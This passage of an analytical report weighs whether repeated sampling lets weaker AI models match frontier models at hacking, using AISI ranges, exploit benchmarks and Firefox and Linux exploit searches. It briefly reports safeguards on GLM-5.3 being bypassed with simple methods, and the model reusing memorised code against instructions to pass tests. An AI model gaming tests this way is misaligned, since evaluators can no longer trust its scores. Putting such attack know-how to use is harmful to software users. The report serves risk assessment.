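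For someone who wants to replace a trained model with an untrained one, adding ability and raising p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, differ only in degree. If the untrained model's p is 0.01, a few hundred attempts can make up for the missing training. If p is one in a billion, training has in practice added the ability. The experiments by Yue and colleagues mostly show the first situation, on fairly short problems. On a task with many unchecked steps, even a modest improvement per step could replace millions of attempts. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether training at a much larger scale would give a different result.

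These experiments suggest that developers should also test earlier versions of a model if they plan to release them. An earlier version can look safer than a later one when each gets one attempt per task, but solve more tasks when each gets several hundred.

### Training compute and the value of extra attempts

More training compute seems to make extra attempts more useful, at least in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and measured pass@k on two programming benchmarks. If Q is pass@k and C is training compute, they found that the results roughly follow

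ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

where A, α, β and δ are constants fitted to the data. For any one model, −ln Q falls as a power of k. (When Q is close to 1, −ln Q is almost the same as the unsolved share.) The last term makes this fall steeper for models with more training compute. A formula fitted to smaller models and at most 32 attempts predicted the remaining HumanEval results with an average relative error of about 8%.

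A weak model needs far more attempts to reach high coverage if its coverage also rises more slowly with repeated sampling. Suppose a stronger model solves 30% of tasks in one attempt and a weaker one solves 10%, and let Q be coverage after k attempts. If −ln Q falls in proportion to k^(−0.3) for both, the weaker model always needs 8.7 times as many attempts to reach the same coverage. If −ln Q falls in proportion to k^(−0.2) for the weaker model, it needs 64 times as many attempts to reach 50% coverage and about 1,500 times as many to reach 90%.

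These findings agree with Schaeffer and colleagues' measurements of the Pythia models, whose exponents also rose with model size. They fit less well with Brown and colleagues' observation that coverage curves within a model family have nearly the same shape. The large gains of very weak models don't contradict these findings, because a model that starts with coverage near zero can multiply it many times and still need far more attempts than a stronger model.

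The evidence on how steep the curves are comes from small models and short programming problems. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, and it made the curves flatter in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Total training compute may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model gains from repeated sampling.

### What carries over to dangerous tasks

Results that assume a perfect verifier apply best to tasks where checking is quick and reliable, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. An attacker can run each exploit on a private copy of the software and see whether it gives them control. A false success does little harm if a second test exposes it, so the penalty for wrong programs, which limited Stroebl and colleagues' models to a few attempts, mostly disappears. The attacker's success rate is then close to coverage.

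A patch is harder to check than an exploit, because it must stop the attack without breaking anything else. In the comparison of four models on SWE-bench Verified, automatic selection scored 3 to 14 percentage points below coverage. Repeated sampling may therefore help attackers who write exploits more than defenders who write patches. The gap is probably smaller when the defender has a working exploit to test the patch against.

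Other dangerous tasks are slow or expensive to check. Someone can easily use a model to generate a thousand versions of a laboratory procedure, but finding out which ones work takes materials, skill and time. Voting or AI judges could narrow the list, but the experiments on mathematics suggest that these methods soon stop improving and may favour a common mistake.

The success rates on these benchmarks don't carry over to real attacks. Most of the benchmark tasks are much shorter than a full attack, and failed attempts use up only computing time. Benchmark problems also have known solutions, whereas someone searching software for new vulnerabilities doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If a model reports a false vulnerability once in every 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts on a program with no flaws will produce about ten false reports.

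## Controlled tests of hacking ability

Unlike most mathematics and programming benchmarks, hacking tests involve long attempts in which models have to explore an unfamiliar system and recover from their own mistakes. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI. In March 2026 it published its study with Irregular on whether the usual limits on these tests led testers to underestimate what models could do. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a selection of its private hacking tasks. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or rounds of acting and reading the result. Some of the models came out in November 2025 and others earlier.

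All the models improved when given more tokens, but the older ones gained less at large budgets. AISI reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it.

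### What longer runs add

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Long runs are therefore an inefficient use of tokens once a model succeeds fairly often. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on a task and doubling the length of the run adds 5 points. One run of double length then succeeds 35% of the time, while two fresh runs of the original length give a 51% chance of at least one success. If the model starts with a 3% chance, the longer run is better, with an 8% chance of success against 6% for two runs.

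AISI and Irregular also measured the cost per success at different cutoffs. As the theory of restarts predicts, the cost on difficult tasks was high for short runs, fell as the cutoff rose, and then rose again as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. AISI's runs never cost more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run.

AISI's follow-up work explains part of the benefit of large token budgets. For each of 78 hacking tasks, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens, out of all runs by eleven models. That token count rose with the time a skilled person would need for the task. Across these tasks and METR's software tasks, a job that takes a person a minute needed thousands of tokens and one that takes an hour needed millions. AISI estimated that a week's work would need billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated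 company network with 32 steps, with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens. If 100 million tokens had been split into ten runs of 10 million, each run would therefore have had almost no chance of success, but three runs of about 33 million might have worked.

The effect on measured ability is large. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. AISI uses 80%. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, uses 50% and based its estimates on 291 tasks and the work of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

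| Model or group | Success rate | Horizon with a small budget | Horizon with a large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model (AISI) | 80% | 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | 4 hours at 50 million |
| The current frontier (AISI) | 80% | 2 hours at 2.5 million | 14 hours at 50 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million |

The first two rows show how far longer runs can substitute for a better model. With 20 times as many tokens, the weaker model had a longer horizon than the frontier did on the small budget. But people with the stronger model can use more tokens too, and at 50 million tokens the frontier's horizon was 14 hours, compared with 4 for the weaker model. If the weaker model's horizon kept growing at the same rate, it would need about 400 million tokens to reach 14 hours. The real figure is probably higher, because AISI found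 that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A model whose horizon has stopped growing with more tokens would not reach 14 hours on any budget.

This is evidence against replacing a strong model with longer runs of a weak one, but much weaker evidence against using many fresh runs. Restarting won't help if the curve flattens because the model lacks an ability the task requires, but it might if most runs have settled on a wrong approach. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget into ten parts helped newer models less than older ones, so older models may even gain relatively more from restarting.

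Sometimes a model fails a task only because it reaches the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. An attacker with several old models could sometimes do better by switching models than by running one of them again.

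### Attempts at a simulated network

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges: "The Last Ones" and one involving a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and progress had not levelled off at 100 million. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain. Better models made a much larger difference. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a nearly sixfold increase in a year and a half.

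None of the seven models finished the company network task. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but by the paper's estimate those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole task. AISI later raised that 14-hour estimate to 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The next table shows how many complete takeovers each model managed, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The last column is an exact 95% confidence interval, a rough guide to how far the true success rate could be from the observed one.

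| Range and model | Successful attempts | Plausible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

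The first version of Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", the industrial range. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later checkpoint, saved after further training, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A few attempts would now probably be enough to get one success, whereas the first version might have failed however many times it tried.

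The difference between 3 and 6 successes on "The Last Ones" is weaker evidence. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. The models with no successes may still be able to complete the task, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time.

With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. If every step carried the same risk of ending the run, a model with that average would complete all 32 steps in about 22% of its runs, and ten runs would all fall short only 9% of the time. The lack of any success in ten runs is therefore weak evidence that the later steps are harder for the model than the earlier ones. The later steps also seem to take people longer. A weak model that gets halfway on average may be far less likely to finish than its average implies.

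Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various hacking benchmarks. The cyber range results support this for the first version of Mythos Preview, which, like GPT-5.5, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that a second company reached the same level within weeks. Because GPT-5.5 was also a new frontier model, its result does not show whether an older model could have reached that level with more attempts.

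### Writing exploits for known flaws

Repeated sampling suits exploit writing better than network attacks, because an attacker can test each exploit on a private copy of the software. Two benchmarks from spring 2026 measure this skill. Both start from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed, so they don't test the ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models performed on both.

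ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs embedded in web pages. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Automatic checks test for 16 capabilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. Each model gets three attempts per vulnerability under standard conditions and three more in which the software prompts it to keep going or to finish in time, for a total of 246 attempts per model.

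Mythos Preview reached the highest capability on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model reached it with the standard software. One other model on the public scoreboard reached it on 2, using a proprietary scaffold, which is private software that guides the model and gives it tools.

The 246 failures reveal very little about any single vulnerability, because a model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would still fail all six attempts about a quarter of the time. The combined result is more informative about an attacker who needs only one of the 41 exploits. If the average success rate were 1% and every vulnerability were equally hard, a model would have only an 8% chance of failing all 246 attempts, so the older models' average was probably below 1%. It could still have been 0.1%, which some attackers could afford if runs were cheap enough. The scoreboard entry with the private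 scaffold also suggests that better tooling can raise a success rate from apparently zero to a measurable level without a new model.

ExploitGym is much larger, with 898 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. It gave each model two hours per task and switched off some of the protections a real system would have. The older model did succeed on some of these tasks.

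| Result on 898 vulnerabilities | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits using the intended flaw | 157 | 15 | 10 |
| All successful break-ins | 226 | 36 | 6 |

The benchmark's official score counts only exploits that use the intended flaw, but an attacker would accept any way in, so the lower row is closer to the practical risk. If each count came from one attempt per vulnerability, Opus 4.6 would need about 25 attempts per break-in and Mythos Preview about 4. Lower prices can make up for a sixfold difference. On ExploitBench, where models had to get past V8's defences, the gap was 21 to 0. The two benchmarks differ too much for a clean comparison, but the contrast suggests that repetition is a better substitute for skill against weakly protected software than against software with its defences switched on.

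Anthropic's own benchmark, SCONE-bench, tests whether models can exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital currency. In the updated version, each model gets eight attempts at each of 12 contracts, in simulation, and its score is the total value of what it could have stolen. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts for a total of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Every other model failed all eight attempts at one contract, and every other model except Claude Opus 4.7 failed all eight at another. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit every contract.

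With some exploits, an attacker may get only one chance on a real target before the exploit crashes the program or is detected. Cheng and colleagues point to one V8 flaw whose known exploits worked only some of the time, while the one Mythos Preview wrote worked almost every time. A weaker model could in principle produce such a reliable exploit after many private attempts, but the attacker would have to test each candidate repeatedly to find the reliable ones, which makes checking more work.

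### Whether successes cluster

The total number of successes doesn't show how much more attempts would help. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 40 vulnerabilities and succeeds in 48 of the 400, or 12%. If its chance is 12% on every vulnerability, ten attempts at each should produce at least one success on about 29 of them, and 24 attempts would give it a 95% chance of succeeding on any one. If it instead nearly always succeeds on five vulnerabilities and never on the other 35, another thousand attempts at those 35 would add nothing. The number of vulnerabilities with at least one success distinguishes the two cases.

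The published results suggest that successes cluster on the same tasks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the top group of capabilities on almost half of the vulnerabilities in its three standard attempts. After three more attempts at each, it had achieved full control on 21 of 41, so the extra attempts seem to have added few new vulnerabilities. AISI's six longest tasks show the same pattern, with Mythos Preview solving all of them on every attempt.

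Because successes cluster, a weak model's low average success rate may come from a handful of easy flaws. An attacker who needs a particular exploit should therefore expect repeated sampling to help less than the average suggests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models with older closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But on the ranges, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that had never been at the frontier. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

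Other estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. Lyptus put it at 5.7 months, and Epoch AI's list of its work on *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. That is somewhat longer than the four-month average Epoch AI measured for general ability earlier in the year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, agreed with AISI's placement of GLM-5.2, judging the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

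All of these figures compare models under equal conditions, so they measure how long open-weight models take to catch up through new releases, not how many attempts an existing open-weight model would need to catch up. Price gives some idea of how many attempts an attacker could afford. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as about two and a half with GLM. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a ratio of about 45 to one. An attacker can therefore afford far more failed attempts with DeepSeek, although GLM-5.2 is the better hacker.

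Longer runs might also let open-weight models catch up, at least in theory. According to Lyptus, horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times as many tokens, which equals about ten months of progress at that rate. If open-weight models gained as much from extra tokens, two and a half times the token budget would make up for a lag of 5.7 months.

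GLM-5.2's performance on AISI's hacking test "The Last Ones" suggests that repeated sampling doesn't let weak models cross dangerous capability thresholds. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then made little further progress, even with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The reason for the stall affects how much repeated sampling would help. If GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps because each step carried the same small chance of failure, it would finish the whole network in about 8% of runs, and 39 attempts, costing roughly $1,800, would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If it lacks a skill that the next step requires, all 39 attempts would fail at that step. A stall at one point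 on the average curve looks more like a missing skill, but AISI would have to report where each run ended to confirm this.

### Catching up through a new release

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did much better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it came out in August 2026 and that Z.ai delayed the release of its weights by two weeks for safety testing. By the company's own figures, its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The benchmark also rewards partial progress, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model completed an exploit in more than half of the cases. Z.ai acknowledged that the model was better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them fully.

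Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits more than twice its predecessor's, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In an analysis from Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple methods, so refusals would do little to slow someone making many attempts.

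GLM-5.3 is an example of a weaker line of models catching up through further training rather than repeated sampling. KrASIA reported that it had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai called its new hacking skills "emergent", a by-product of broader reinforcement learning. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. On either account, the change came from training that rewards success.

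Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. If the same is true of GLM-5.3's training, GLM-5.2 might have written some of GLM-5.3's exploits if given a few hundred attempts at each. Running GLM-5.2 many times on the vulnerabilities that only GLM-5.3 exploited would show whether the training added ability or only raised p. Until someone does this, the improvement between the two releases isn't evidence for or against repeated sampling.

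Kimi K3, like GLM-5.3, is an example of an open-weight model catching up through a new release. It did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary tests by AISI and CAISI, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits.

Complete attacks remained difficult for these models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and it completed 3 of them at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

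A separate test by Irregular suggests that the high scores may partly reflect code remembered from training. Irregular's staff planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs the staff examined. Comparing the remembered original with the altered version can reveal the planted flaw. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it, and closed models use their memory in this way too. Success rates measured on famous open-source code may therefore be too high for a company's private software, and estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs would then be too low. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which use published and repaired flaws, could have a similar weakness. SCONE-bench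 avoids it by using only exploits reported after the models' training data ends.

### Defenders, alarms and many more attempts

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, and they have no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. These conditions make the attack easier for every model, but they overstate the ability of weak models most, because weak models fail more often before they succeed.

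A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps going until one of these things happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table compares a model that succeeds in 30% of attempts with one that succeeds in 1%. Both have an unlimited budget.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | p = 0.3 | p = 0.01 |
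|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |

If no one is monitoring for attacks, the two models differ only in cost. If one failed attempt in twenty ends the attack, the stronger model still nearly always succeeds, while the weaker one usually fails, however cheap its attempts are. This calculation doesn't apply to work on a private copy of a program, or to an attacker who can move on to another company after being shut out. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, and the results will be direct evidence on whether repeated attempts by a weak model can substitute for a stronger one.

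The tests also made few attempts. AISI used five on most narrow tasks and no more than fifteen per model on the ranges in its published comparison, ExploitBench used six per vulnerability, and SCONE-bench used eight. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per problem in their mathematics experiments. On a network of 32 steps, a thousand runs of a strong model, Opus 4.6, would cost about $85,000, but a thousand runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $1,200 at advertised prices. If DeepSeek failed every time, its success rate would almost certainly be below about 0.3%, whereas ten failures could not rule out a much higher rate.

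## Real software and the claim that only frontier models pose a cyber risk

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found many flaws in real software that people had overlooked for ten or twenty years. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. The model could also write exploits, and people who were not security experts could use it for both tasks.

Fasano and colleagues later explained that Anthropic withheld the model because the company considered it the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and expected other models to follow. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

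This claim was about timing, and the head start was short. About five weeks after the announcement, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. By September, Fasano and colleagues considered the open-weight GLM-5.3 comparable too.

A stronger claim is that only frontier models can do this kind of work, so weaker models pose no serious risk. This claim is wrong if a weaker model can get the same results with more attempts or more help. A new model that catches up with an older frontier model doesn't refute it, since the two may have the same abilities.

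### Money against intelligence

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig wrote that brute force suits the search for exploits because the problem is well defined and the answers can be checked. AISI had seen no sign of diminishing returns at 100 million tokens per attempt. Breunig concluded that attackers will spend up to an exploit's market value and that defenders must outspend them.

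His evidence came from Mythos Preview, which took over AISI's network in 3 of 10 attempts. At $12,500 per attempt, each success costs about $42,000 on average. This shows that money helps someone who already has a very strong model, but not that money can replace such a model.

Outspending the attacker also gives less protection than his rule suggests. Suppose both sides use the same model, all runs are independent, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. Let x be the chance that the attacker misses a particular flaw after spending its whole budget. If the defender spends the same amount, the chance that the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it is x(1 − x), which is at most 25%. With ten flaws at this maximum, the attacker has a 94% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the defender spends three times as much as the attacker, the chance for one flaw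 is x³(1 − x), which is at most about 11%. With ten flaws at that maximum, the attacker still has a 67% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

A better model helps the defender much as more runs do, since tripling a small p has the same effect as tripling the number of runs. Spending more on runs can therefore substitute for using a better model, and vice versa, unless p is zero for one side.

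antirez thinks that it often is zero. Breunig had compared security to the "proof of work" behind cryptocurrencies, in which computers guess until one of them finds a number with a rare property. Every guess there has a chance, so enough guesses will succeed. With bugs, antirez argues, different runs explore different paths, but a model eventually exhausts the ones that are meaningful to it. After that, its intelligence is the limit.

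He tested this on the OpenBSD bug and named GPT-OSS-120b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as one that readers could try. He found that weak models sometimes reported one of the faults behind the bug because the code resembled known kinds of bugs, but they didn't understand how the faults combined. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, since they made fewer false claims but still couldn't see the real problem. If he is right, counting reports of a bug overstates p for the weakest models. But he doesn't say how many runs he made, so his trials don't give an upper limit on p.

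Anthropic's own discovery of the bug depended on repetition. The company ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000, and got several dozen other findings as well. It's unclear how many runs found the famous bug. If only one did, a model with a tenth of that success rate would need about 10,000 runs, which would cost $200,000 at the same price per run, or $2,000 at a hundredth of the price.

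### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE tried to show that small models could already do much of the work. For each of two bugs from Anthropic's announcement, it gave eight small or cheap models the flawed code and some context, but no tools, and asked for a security assessment in a single reply. All eight detected the bug in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

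The OpenBSD bug was much harder. AISLE graded the eight answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b got the A+ for explaining how the separate faults combine, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 got an A−. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD bug perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

The result for GPT-OSS-120b contradicts antirez's statement that a weak model will never understand this bug. One success in a single try shows that p is above zero, though it could still be as low as 5%. AISLE made the task easier by pointing the model at the right function. The other results also came from single tries, so the models that failed might have succeeded with more.

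After AISLE published these results, Chase Brower reported that GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in the test, still flagged a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after it had been repaired. AISLE then ran six of the models three times on each version. The models flagged a flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm every time the code was safe, so their success on the original code means very little. This fits antirez's account of models that react to suspicious-looking code. More runs, or a vote among them, wouldn't correct such an error. Only GPT-OSS-120b, the model he had named, was right in all six runs.

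Stronger models are not always better at avoiding false alarms. AISLE also tested more than 25 models on a short, harmless piece of code that looks like it has a common security flaw. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified it as safe, while every Anthropic model up to Claude Opus 4.5 got it wrong. The test used only one snippet, from a well-known set of exercises that was probably in large models' training data.

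AISLE agreed that Brower's test was fair, and suggested that its prompt had encouraged the models to look for flaws. It argued that because models raise false alarms, they need a good system around them to choose the code, check the reports and discard the bad ones. With such a system, it claimed, running many adequate models across all the code would work better than running one brilliant model on places chosen by guesswork.

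That answer changes the question from what a small model can do to what it can do inside an expert's system. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, just as Anthropic has an interest in the value of frontier models. AISLE's system had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects. The system used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, but its best results came from other companies' models, which could also be frontier models. AISLE doesn't say how many of the flaws were found by small models. It also says its test didn't measure whether small models could search a whole codebase and build an exploit by themselves.

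### A hundred runs on one flaw

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan measured what AISLE and antirez were arguing about. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how he used OpenAI's o3 to look for flaws in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. He gave the model code to read but no tools. To see how reliable it was, he first ran o3 and two Anthropic models 100 times each on a flaw he had already found himself. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

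| Model | Runs that found the flaw | Plausible success rates | Attempts for a 95% chance at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 of 100 | 3.5% to 15% | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | unknown |

At the observed rates, Sonnet 3.7 would need almost three times as many attempts to match o3. That ratio is very uncertain even after a hundred runs, because the plausible ranges for the two models' success rates overlap. The runs also can't show whether Sonnet 3.5 was incapable of finding the flaw or just needed several hundred attempts.

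o3 produced 28 false reports alongside its 8 correct ones, so Heelan would have had to read between four and five reports for each real find. He also chose which code o3 read. When he gave it several times as much, it found the same flaw only once in 100 runs. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 299 attempts instead of 36. A person or program that narrows the search can therefore save as many attempts as a much better model would.

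The runs on the larger body of code also turned up the flaw named in the post's title, which Heelan had not known about. Repeated attempts with a model that is now old found something new in real software, but the method still depended on an expert who could recognise the one good report.

### Firefox and Chrome

A software flaw is easier to find once its fix is public. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and the time in between is called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use that time to build an attack.

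GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study, the model received the relevant version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It worked without help for up to 48 hours, choosing the flaws and the plan of attack itself.

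GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. None of the companies serving the model blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a real attacker could have given the same description.

Total spending on Firefox was above $100,000, including building a realistic offline environment and running early tests. That comes to more than $16,000 per version. The lower figure is the better guide for an attacker who already has a working set-up, and the higher one for an attacker starting from nothing.

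The six successes are also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw, which let them bypass Firefox's normal protections. Mozilla fixed that second flaw in the next release, on 27 October, after the researchers reported it. Success against later versions may therefore be rarer or cost more.

Frontier models had been able to build exploits of this kind since the spring. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, built fewer. GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't mean it had a higher success rate than Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 could pick any fix in a release, while Mythos Preview had to work from each patch. A model that succeeds on 44% of patches, as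 Mythos Preview did, has a 95% chance of exploiting at least one of five if the results are independent.

Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Google Chrome, but it failed. If all the money went on attempts costing $1,000 each, a hundred failures would mean that p is probably below 3%, so a success would cost at least $33,000 on average. If half went on preparation, leaving enough for fifty attempts, the upper limit on p rises to about 6% and the minimum average cost falls to $17,000. A well-funded attacker could afford either amount.

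Chrome was harder than Firefox for this model and set-up, since similar spending produced six successes on Firefox and none on Chrome. The failure doesn't show that p is zero, or that no open-weight model can break into Chrome. The researchers call it weak evidence, because better prompts or a newer open-weight model might succeed. If a frontier model with the same tools and budget broke into Chrome, that would be evidence for the frontier-only claim.

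GLM-5.3 is a weaker model only in a limited sense. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places it level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The Firefox result refutes the idea that only the newest closed models are dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a 2024 model could do the same with a thousand runs.

### OpenAI's search of Linux

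In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a much larger search. OpenAI's system found 948 flaws in the core of Linux that would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, and proposed a fix for each. The run cost $1.2 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

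Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), a Polish report on the run, says that one group of agents first picked 5,034 targets to search, containing about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the total. This step cost $3,426, less than 0.3% of the cost of the run. Other agents then searched the targets, tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on a running system, and wrote exploits.

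Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents suspected 2,308 flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. They wrote 1,169 working exploits, which covered 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI removed duplicates. The tests used a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on.

OpenAI had made a similar search in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

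| Search | Flaws exploited | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1.21 million | $1,279 |

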